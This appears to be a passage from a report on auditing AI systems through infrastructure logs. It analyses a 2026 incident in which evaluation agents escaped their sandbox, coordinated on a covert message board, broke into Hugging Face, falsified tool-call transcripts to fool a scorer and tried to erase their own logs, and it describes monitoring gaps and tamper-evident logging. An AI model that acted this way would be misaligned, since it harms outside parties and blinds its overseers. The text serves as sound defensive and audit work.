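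The match on 20 July came from an account at an outside storage service, where agents had kept stolen credentials and other files. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials there, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response. It also reported that it had come across the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's repository in its investigation.

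The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because agents had found some Hugging Face users' credentials on the open internet, where other attackers could have found them too. The hostname and the storage account are much more specific, and all three details are unlikely to have appeared in two companies' investigations by chance.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports more than 17,000 recorded events but says that the company did not know which model powered the agents. It suggests either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Neither description fits an unreleased model being tested by its own developer. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

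### Why the alerts did not end the evaluation

OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the on-call staff advised letting the run continue on 27 June. One likely factor is that ExploitGym tests hacking, so a port sweep by its agents could easily look like part of the test. Monitoring for such an evaluation has to distinguish normal sweeps of the machine the agent has to attack from abnormal sweeps of the surrounding research network.

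The responders in June knew that agents were exchanging messages through the repository, but on 5 and 6 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Staff therefore fixed the break-in they could see and restarted the evaluations. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

Even earlier, around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

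OpenAI now runs software that monitors models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The company claims this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. More importantly, the company had already had about two weeks' warning from the port-sweep alert, and another alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

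### Who made each request

Many research workloads shared a single credential for the repository by design. The repository's records could link an upload to that credential but not, on their own, to a specific agent. The `deploy-bot` account causes the same problem on a cluster, where a few engineers share it.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. This probably did little to improve attribution, because the replacement repository still let agents do some things without logging in.

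The repository also hid where the agents' traffic was going, because it made outside connections on their behalf, as a proxy does. The agents also relayed requests through outside services, including a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider.

Some requests on 26 May instead went through a web cache that OpenAI had set up to control internet access. In its report, OpenAI reconstructs part of that evening almost minute by minute, including when an agent first wrote to a Hugging Face repository. Just over an hour after the first request through the cache, agents ran a web search through a relay that they had set up on Hugging Face's own platform. A flow record would have shown only a connection to Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still identify the search, either from the logged request or from an agent's transcript.

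Investigators also had the names that agents chose for themselves and put in their messages, but these were weak evidence because any agent could write under another's name. On 13 July, a few agents began to add cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. METR found 19 names with published keys and 429 messages with valid signatures, out of more than 70,000 messages and files. Even with a valid signature, an investigator still needs a transcript to find out which agent held the key.

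### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face first noticed the attack through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Only several alerts taken together revealed the break-in. The attack spread through the company's clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

The company published a detailed timeline on 27 July. It reported about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*) and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The total includes only the actions the company could recover, so the true number may be higher.

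Hugging Face reconstructed the actions mainly from the agent's logs, which it found on a code sandbox the agent had used. These logs were closer to an application trace than to an infrastructure record. Such logs can contain the exact commands, but the attacker controlled the sandbox where they were stored. As with the tool calls in the `chat-7b` audit, an investigator has to match each logged command to its effect in the victim's own records, such as a new pod or a read of a stored secret.

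noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of reconstructed actions for each day. The last column of the table draws on OpenAI's and METR's accounts.

| Date | Actions | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Took control of the sandbox on Modal |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Found working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Broke into Hugging Face's servers |
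| 12 July | 3,892 | Spread further, though many agents stopped at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copied source code, then lost access |

About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July, the same day that traffic on the agents' message board peaked, according to METR. The drop on 12 July fits METR's finding that many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped early that day. Records from two companies therefore show a similar rise and fall in the attack's activity.

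The start of the attack is less clear. Hugging Face's logs probably came from the sandbox on Modal, but they begin six hours before OpenAI says agents first ran code there (08:30 on 9 July). Hugging Face may have counted earlier, unsuccessful attempts. OpenAI's timeline supports this explanation, because it shows agents sharing instructions for attacking that sandbox at 03:32.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log. The agents built the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, so neither the log nor the credentials in it left the company.

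The disclosure gives no error rate for this analysis. METR also relied heavily on AI agents and found that they made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Hugging Face's totals may well be sound, but an auditor should check a sample of the 6,280 clusters by hand before relying on those totals.

### How much the transcripts covered

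METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They could ask for data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the part of the repository that had served as the main message board.

That copy contained about 20 million entries. METR worked directly with the 1.2 million that began with a marker the agents used for messages. Most were fragments of files, which METR put back together, leaving about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the team also examined the remaining 18.8 million entries. These entries didn't look like deliberate messages, but fewer than 5% looked like normal use of a package repository, so a routine check of the repository's contents might have revealed the misuse.

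OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for known signs of the break-in. To test the set's completeness, METR took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, METR could trace only three to a transcript in the set, although OpenAI later traced six. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

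A search for known signs tends to miss anything investigators don't yet know about. For METR's third visit, OpenAI used a broader rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. METR discovered only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool calls.

METR repeated its test with 100 random messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that had written them, and another six only to the agent. It couldn't identify the agent behind the remaining message. Some transcripts ended too early, and others had gaps because the agent's container had been reset.

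METR concluded that its transcripts held slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A result of 93 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 86% to 97%. However, a separate estimate that resets had removed 3–4% of the agents' activity also suggests that the gaps were small.

The sample measures coverage of the message board only. An agent that joined the attack without using the board would be missing from both the messages and the transcripts. Agents also communicated elsewhere, such as in Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the repository. That is consistent with METR's understanding, though METR did not check the figure carefully.

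The auditor of `chat-7b` could use the same method on a longer agent run. They would draw 100 random requests from `ops-agent`'s address in the API server's audit log and look for each one in the agent's transcript. If seven were missing, the auditor would have a rough estimate of the share of requests the transcript leaves out, and seven specific requests to ask about.

### Reconstructing the time of each action

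The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct the missing times. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the time from its surroundings, for example by checking the computer's date, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

To test this method, METR hid known times and estimated each one from those around it. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These tests mostly covered stretches with many known times, so they probably overstate the method's accuracy.

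OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. METR had found times for ten of them in the transcript, which were correct to within a few seconds, and its estimates for the other ten were correct to within a few minutes.

That is good enough to establish the order of events over four days, but far too imprecise for AgentSight's approach, which links a model's answer to a system event within half a second. It also left METR unsure which agent had first falsified a tool call, because one apparent case seemed to come before the message board existed. METR thinks a wrong time, a transcript in the wrong order or a false detection could explain this.

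METR's times agree well with OpenAI's for the main stages of the attack.

| Event | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | About 09:40 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | About 04:40 |
| Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | About 16:00 |

This is not fully independent confirmation, since METR used the companies' timelines for some technical details.

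The two accounts differ on when the main message board began. OpenAI's list gives the first message after the repository's replacement as a folder that an agent created at 16:01 on 8 July. METR dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00, and reports that the agent that posted it had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create folders and had made several as tests. Both accounts may therefore be right about the folder created at around 16:00 and differ only on whether it was a message. To tell a message from a test, an investigator needs the agent's reasoning as well as a log of the folder's creation.

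### What the agents wanted

The reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In the passage Schneier quotes, the company says it believes they wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

METR based this partly on 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An AI analysis found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate, so the reports may differ partly in emphasis.

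The agents were interested in the scorer because they mistakenly believed that it would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Nobody could have discovered this belief from network or storage records, but it explains much of the agents' behaviour, including their attempts to falsify transcripts.

Impossible tasks made cheating more attractive. OpenAI found 198 tasks, 22% of the test's 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could calculate this share only by combining the repository's contents with the test results, which together show more clearly who used the board than either record could alone.

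### Records within the agents' reach

Some of the evidence came from systems that agents had controlled. Agents obtained administrator access to the repository on 13 July and again on 19 July, so they might have been able to change or delete messages before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. METR saw agents try to do this but never saw them succeed. It thinks significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out, partly because it had no transcripts from the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems.

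The earlier message board is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI says it preserved the compromised repository's storage on 5 July and put a new one into service the next day. METR saw no messages between 26 June and 6 July, and only one transcript from before the replacement. It had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no other critical steps occurred in this period.

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, about five and a half hours after that day's alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The report doesn't mention any use of these credentials to interfere with the sensors, but an auditor would want evidence that the tool's records from later that day were still reliable.

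The list of events also includes the deletion of agent-created pods at 17:11 on 19 July, but it doesn't show whether agents or staff deleted them. This matters because staff might have been cleaning up, while agents might have been removing evidence.

In a separate attack, agents got the repository's cache to store their own image under the name of a trusted container image. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the image. That finding is less reassuring if the logs OpenAI searched were incomplete, and the report doesn't specify what they covered. The image digests of containers that started in that period would provide a separate check on whether any of them ran the agents' image.

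### Falsified transcripts

METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board. Some of the transcripts showed a false result, and others showed a different command from the one that had run. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests.

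Many more agents considered tampering with their transcripts. At least 20% expressed clear interest, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. Where METR could see a reason, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not human reviewers.

METR detected the falsification by reading the transcripts, in which the agents described what they were doing and their preparations were visible. This method works on agents that don't hide their reasoning. METR acknowledges that successful, large-scale tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, but argues that it would have expected to see some attempts between small tests and complete success. That argument is reasonable, but it still relies on the transcripts, whose reliability is in question.

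A record from outside the agents' machines would be a better test. Some agents gained control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, so they may also have been able to tamper with monitoring software inside that machine. Network equipment or a storage service outside the machine would be harder for them to influence. If a transcript showed a command that only printed a word while a flow record showed a large transfer, investigators could detect the conflict without relying on the agent's reasoning.

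OpenAI's report appears to contradict METR. It says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. There are several ways in which both statements could be true:

- OpenAI may mean attempts to edit or delete a log after the event. METR agrees that these failed. Agents changed log files that they could reach, but a different system had produced the transcripts that METR read.
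- OpenAI may mean that nobody altered the stored log. A log can accurately preserve a false result that a compromised tool has sent to it, in which case the log has integrity but its content is still wrong.
- The graders and monitors may read a different record from the one that METR received. In this test, no grader read the transcripts at all, so a false result in a transcript could not have misled one.

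Without one of these qualifications, the two statements conflict. A monitor that read METR's transcripts would have read false results as real. METR thought that any grader OpenAI used would probably have read transcripts like the ones METR received. The evidence therefore supports OpenAI's statement only in a narrow sense, and an auditor shouldn't take that statement as assurance that the transcripts are accurate.

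The reports don't resolve the matter. OpenAI had reviewed METR's drafts, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report before both were published on 26 August. OpenAI could settle it by comparing the false entries in the 96 transcripts with the logs that its monitors would have received for the same actions.

### What OpenAI changed in its monitoring

OpenAI's report describes several changes to what the company records and who responds, though many of them were still in progress in August:

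- All research environments will have the same basic monitoring of identities, networks and the control plane.
- Additional sensors on servers will look for unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges.
- Monitoring of approved network connections will look for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic.
- Decoys will raise an alarm if an agent touches them, and automated tests will check whether the controls work.
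- Chain-of-thought monitoring now covers training by reinforcement learning and evaluations of OpenAI's leading models. The company previously concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents.

Monitoring approved connections is the change most relevant to the package repository, which was an approved destination throughout. A volume limit might have detected the 731 MB file an agent downloaded through the repository on 12 July, but probably not the short messages on the board.

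OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alarms from the chain-of-thought monitors. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alarms page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

This reverses the presumption on 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. But the 30-minute rule covers alarms about a model's behaviour, and the warning in June came from a network sensor. OpenAI says it is also developing rules for escalating security signals, which would have to cover warnings like that one.

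The published plan doesn't mention giving each agent its own account. OpenAI has removed the repository from these sandboxes, but agents that share a credential for any other service would leave the same gap in that service's log.

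## Integrity, retention and auditors' access

OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the repository that held their own messages, so investigators could not rule out that the agents had edited them. Copying each message on arrival to storage the agents could not access would have removed most of that doubt, but this cannot be done afterwards. Auditors depend on decisions made months earlier about where to write logs, how long to keep them and who may see them.

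### Where to write a log

A log is safest where the people and programs it describes can't change it.

| Where the system writes the log | Who could alter it |
|---|---|
| A file inside the container | The workload |
| A file on the server | The server's administrators, or a workload that escapes its container |
| A log store in the same cloud account | The account's administrators |
| A log store in a separate account | That account's administrators, who should be different people |
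| A store that an outside party holds | The outside party |

A separate account is usually enough for a company checking its own agents. An outsider auditing the company needs the option in the last row, because the same managers may control both accounts.

The sending system needs permission to add entries, but not to change or delete them. Some storage services can also block deletions for a set period. For example, S3's compliance mode stops even the account's owner from deleting a protected file before a chosen date.

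Log entries should also be sent off the machine as soon as they are written. METR saw agents try to trigger resets of their own containers, which would have wiped recent activity from their transcripts. It saw no attempt succeed in the period it studied, but a log already sent outside the container would have survived a reset.

Infrastructure records don't help auditors if somebody stops the logging software or feeds it false entries. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat their observability tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. That would mean giving the logging software the same protection as the systems it monitors, including an alert when it stops.

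### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. For each new entry, the system computes a hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The example below uses invented four-character hashes, but real ones commonly have 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, `deploy-bot` created `chat-7b` | 0000 | 3f9a |
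| 2 | 22:05, an engineer's account opened a shell | 3f9a | 7c1e |
| 3 | 23:30, `deploy-bot` edited `chat-7b` | 7c1e | d482 |

If an administrator changes entry 2 to name `deploy-bot` instead of the engineer, the entry's hash changes, say to b930. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, 7c1e, so the two no longer match.

The administrator can repair the chain by recomputing entry 3 with b930 as the previous hash. This makes the chain consistent again but changes its last hash from d482 to, say, 05e7. An auditor who received d482 at midnight would notice the change, but one who first sees the log a week later would not. The same applies to deletions from the end, because removing entry 3 leaves a valid chain of two entries.

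Protection against tampering comes mostly from having someone other than the log's keeper hold the latest hash. AWS's CloudTrail offers a version of this. When a customer turns on validation, AWS produces an hourly file of hashes of the logs it has delivered, links that file to the previous one and signs it. The customer can't forge AWS's signature, so an auditor can detect a changed log file even if the customer has had it for months.

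### Merkle-tree logs

An auditor checking one entry in a hash chain against the latest hash has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs.

Suppose a log has eight entries, whose hashes are h1 to h8. The system hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and does the same with the other pairs. It then combines h12 and h34 into h1234, and h56 and h78 into h5678. Finally, it combines those two into a single hash, the root, which depends on all eight entries.

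An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the log's operator gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then computes:

1. h3 from the text of the entry
2. h34 from h3 and h4
3. h1234 from h12 and h34
4. the root from h1234 and h5678

If the result matches the root that the auditor already holds, entry 3 is in the log with exactly that text. The number of hashes needed for this check grows very slowly with the size of the log, and a log with about a million entries requires only 20.

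A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. When the log had four entries, its root was h1234. If the operator now supplies h5678, the auditor can combine it with the old root and check that the result is the new root. The first four entries must then be unchanged and in the same order. (Most other sizes need a few more hashes.)

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to expose certificates issued for a website without its owner's knowledge. An operator could still keep two versions of a log and show each to a different auditor. Both versions would pass every test, so auditors need to compare roots with each other or have the operator publish them.

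Neither structure can show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, so a false result from a compromised tool would pass both proofs. An auditor also cannot use them to detect an event that nobody logged, such as a hidden training job, because the tree would still be valid.

### Signed readings and attestation

Software can alter a GPU reading before any log receives it. A digital signature can help. If a chip signs each reading with a private key that nobody can extract, anyone with the matching public key can check that the reading came from that chip and hasn't changed since it was signed.

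Rahman and Tajdari list three things that their training detector would need before a regulator could use it on an operator's own machines:

- A protected path from the chip's counters to the monitoring software.
- A signed channel from the GPU to the verifier. Messages must be tied to a fresh random number, so that the operator can't replay old readings.
- Proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. Otherwise an operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

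The third item requires attestation. As a machine starts, a trusted component hashes each piece of software before running it, and the hardware signs the hashes. The verifier compares the signed hashes with those of approved versions.

NVIDIA's H100 can already produce a signed report in its confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data while the chip is using it. An auditor can use the report to check that the chip is genuine and which firmware (built-in software) it is running. But the report doesn't provide a signed history of the chip's power readings or show whether a job was training a model. Rahman and Tajdari leave the hardware that their method needs for others to work out.

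Heim and colleagues say that a provider can't currently verify more detailed facts, such as which type of data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope that, with more research, confidential computing could let customers prove such facts without revealing the data.

Even perfect attestation would cover only the chips that take part. If the party running `chat-7b` had sixteen attested H200s and another sixteen that it never declared, all the signed readings could be correct and the audit could still miss the training. The auditor would need an inventory of the hardware, and probably a visit to check it.

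### Testing whether a log is complete

An auditor can check for missing entries most easily when the system numbers each entry in sequence. If a log contains entries 1041, 1042 and 1045, then 1043 and 1044 are missing. The system that creates the entries has to number them, because a collector that numbers entries on arrival can't leave a gap for one it never received.

Even when entries are numbered consecutively, missing entries at the end of a log leave no gap in the numbering, so the system should also write a short entry at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Kubernetes request identifiers aren't consecutive, so an auditor has to rely on other signs of missing entries, such as the server's count of lost events or an hour without entries on a busy cluster.

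Comparing two independent sources can give an estimate of how much is missing. Suppose the process log on the third server shows 200 commands that `ops-agent` sent to the API server, the audit log shows 180, and 160 appear in both. The audit log then caught 160 of the 200 that the process log shows, or 80%. If the two logs miss commands independently, the estimated total is:

200 × 180 ÷ 160 = 225

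The two logs together contain 220 different commands, so about five are probably missing from both. The estimate is too low if the same problem keeps commands out of both logs, such as an outage on the third server or a route that avoids both systems. For the same reason, two logs that pass through the same collector are a poor choice for this test.

If one source is large, the auditor can check a random sample, as METR did with 100 messages. The auditor should decide in advance whether a match means finding the agent or finding the exact action, because METR's coverage looked higher when finding the agent was enough.

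If an auditor samples 100 actions and finds all of them in the log, up to about 3% of all actions could still be missing from it, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 0.1%, the auditor would have to find all of about 3,000 sampled actions.

The auditor can also perform known actions and check whether the records contain them. On the `chat-7b` servers, the auditor could open a shell, read a file of an unusual size, send it from one server to the other and train a small model for ten minutes. The auditor then looks for each action in the audit log, storage log, flow records and GPU readings, and checks the account, time and size. The same test shows how late entries arrive and how far apart the clocks are.

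According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, and staff from METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one of those at OpenAI could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of monitoring.

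A test today can't prove that the logs worked on the third evening, though, and the party might recognise the auditor's account and log its requests with special care. To check the logs from that evening, the auditor needs records that somebody else made at the time. If `chat-7b` had real customers, some of them probably kept their own records of requests. A customer's record of normal answers at 22:30 would be good evidence that at least part of the service was still running, and those requests should also appear in the party's logs.

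### What the law requires companies to keep

The main European rules on AI logs are in three articles of the EU's AI Act. They apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system.

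| Article | What it requires | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime | None given |
| 19 | The provider must keep those logs, if it controls them | Six months |
| 26 | The deployer must keep those logs, if it controls them | Six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month retention period. The EU has also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

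These articles cover the AI system's own events. Article 12 requires logging of events that help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. It gives a detailed list only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. That list includes the start and end of each use, the database searched and the input that produced a match. None of the three articles mentions control-plane logs, flow records or GPU readings, and a cloud company that only rents out servers would normally be neither provider nor deployer. A company could keep all the logs the Act requires for six months and still lose its cluster events after an hour.

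An ordinary chat service like `chat-7b` would probably not count as high-risk, so the three articles would not apply to it. They would apply if the party used the model to rank job applicants. Fine-tuning the model at 22:10 might then be the kind of substantial change that the log should help to reveal, but the log would still come from the party's own software.

Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which provides for independent audits of AI developers from 2028. An audit can cover infrastructure records when the auditor needs them to test a claim, such as one about who can copy a model's weights. But an auditor in 2028 will have only the records that the developer chose to keep or that another rule required it to keep.

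### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

A company may keep excellent records but let outsiders see few of them. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation.

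METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. METR's private report contained over 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the head of one of the organisations involved. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which carries a New York Times report, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, says that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.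 Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that the nuclear and aviation industries also have intellectual property to protect and still give outsiders access. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these are the named critics' own views.)

The length of the visits also mattered. The team could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, at first for two days and eventually for six. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told the newspaper that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. More time might have changed their view further.

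METR replies to such criticism in a footnote to its report. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. They also say that OpenAI was very forthcoming with answers and extra data, and that the exercise set a strong precedent. METR was not paid for the work, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credit for the analysis. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

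The reply is persuasive about the findings that METR published, many of which are embarrassing for OpenAI. METR also states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. The footnote raises more concern about emphasis, because a reader can't tell which passages the investigators softened. Their integrity also can't make up for the questions they weren't allowed to ask.

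The day before the first visit began, METR had published its own proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies should log these incidents systematically and allow a deeper investigation of the most serious ones. Compared with that proposal, the OpenAI investigation left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

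### Access agreements since the summer

OpenAI has since given outsiders more access, but the terms vary a good deal. The table compares the incident investigation, the three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, and an assessment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

| | Incident investigation | Test of monitoring | Apollo's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days | 21 July to 11 August | Four months |
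| Access | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Internal code, documents and some staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Publication | METR could say whether redactions mattered | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions | Two reports, which can explain the effect of redactions |

In the test of monitoring, the researchers had much deeper access but could publish much less. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, where they worked on company devices that never left the building. These precautions fairly directly address companies' fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Hiding the existence of redactions is harder to justify, because readers can be told that something is missing without being told what it is.

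Apollo's terms are better on this point. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This rule makes infrastructure records more valuable, because Apollo could use a log entry to establish independently what an employee said.

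Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, contrasts this with the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. It quotes METR's view that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's new assessment will be narrower than METR proposed.

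That article's headline seems too harsh, since an assessor who can publish an unfavourable finding has some real independence. But the objection about selection is sound. An auditor should choose the sample, or at least set the rule for choosing it, and should be free to publish that rule.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may have access to, depending on the evaluation: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff. Control-plane logs, flow records and power readings aren't on the list, although "monitoring systems" might include some of them. An assessor who wants to compare a transcript with the network's records should therefore ask for those records by name before signing.

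Infrastructure records can also expose people who have nothing to do with the audit. A flow log from a shared cloud shows which outside services each tenant uses, file names in a storage log can reveal an unannounced product, and command lines sometimes contain passwords. A provider can limit this exposure by running the auditor's search itself and releasing only the matching entries. With a Merkle-tree log, it can also prove that those entries are genuine without disclosing the text of the others. The provider should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a predictable entry and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

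### Cloud providers as record keepers

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers keep records on behalf of regulators, much as banks and telephone companies already do. The records would show governments who is using computing power for AI, connect accounts to real companies, and help investigators reconstruct incidents. Regulators could see general usage figures on request, while providers would keep more detailed records confidential unless a legal case or an enforcement action required them.

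The proposal works well for auditing a tenant. The provider needs many of these records anyway to bill customers and run its service, and the tenant can't rewrite the provider's copy. The provider's records would also cover incidents where the developer kept poor records or had reason to keep none.

A provider's records are weaker evidence when the provider and the developer are partners, because both then profit from fast progress in AI. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Regulators would also have to inspect the providers, for example with spot checks. These measures are sensible, but they require a capable regulator before audits can rely on the providers at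 all.

Privacy is another objection. Heim and colleagues answer that the scheme would cover only the few companies that train the most advanced models, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals, not companies. That answer works for a list of large training runs but less well for detailed logs, which contain the names and habits of employees and users.

Governments might also misuse the records. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. Foreign customers might therefore avoid providers in any country with such a scheme, or move to a country with looser rules. Europe's highest court has already struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. To address this, a provider could report to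 the government of the customer's own country, if the two governments had agreed to share some of the information. A customer could also split a training run among several providers, which would then have to compare records without revealing their other customers' business.

The proposal by Heim and colleagues has also lost its original legal basis, a US executive order that ended in January 2025. Under that order, the government planned to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs.

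A revived scheme with the same threshold would not cover a job as small as `chat-7b`. The provider would still have a bill for two servers for seven days. The auditor would need the detailed records to learn about the shell at 22:05 or the traffic at 22:10, but those records raise the most objections and the provider has the least commercial reason to keep them.
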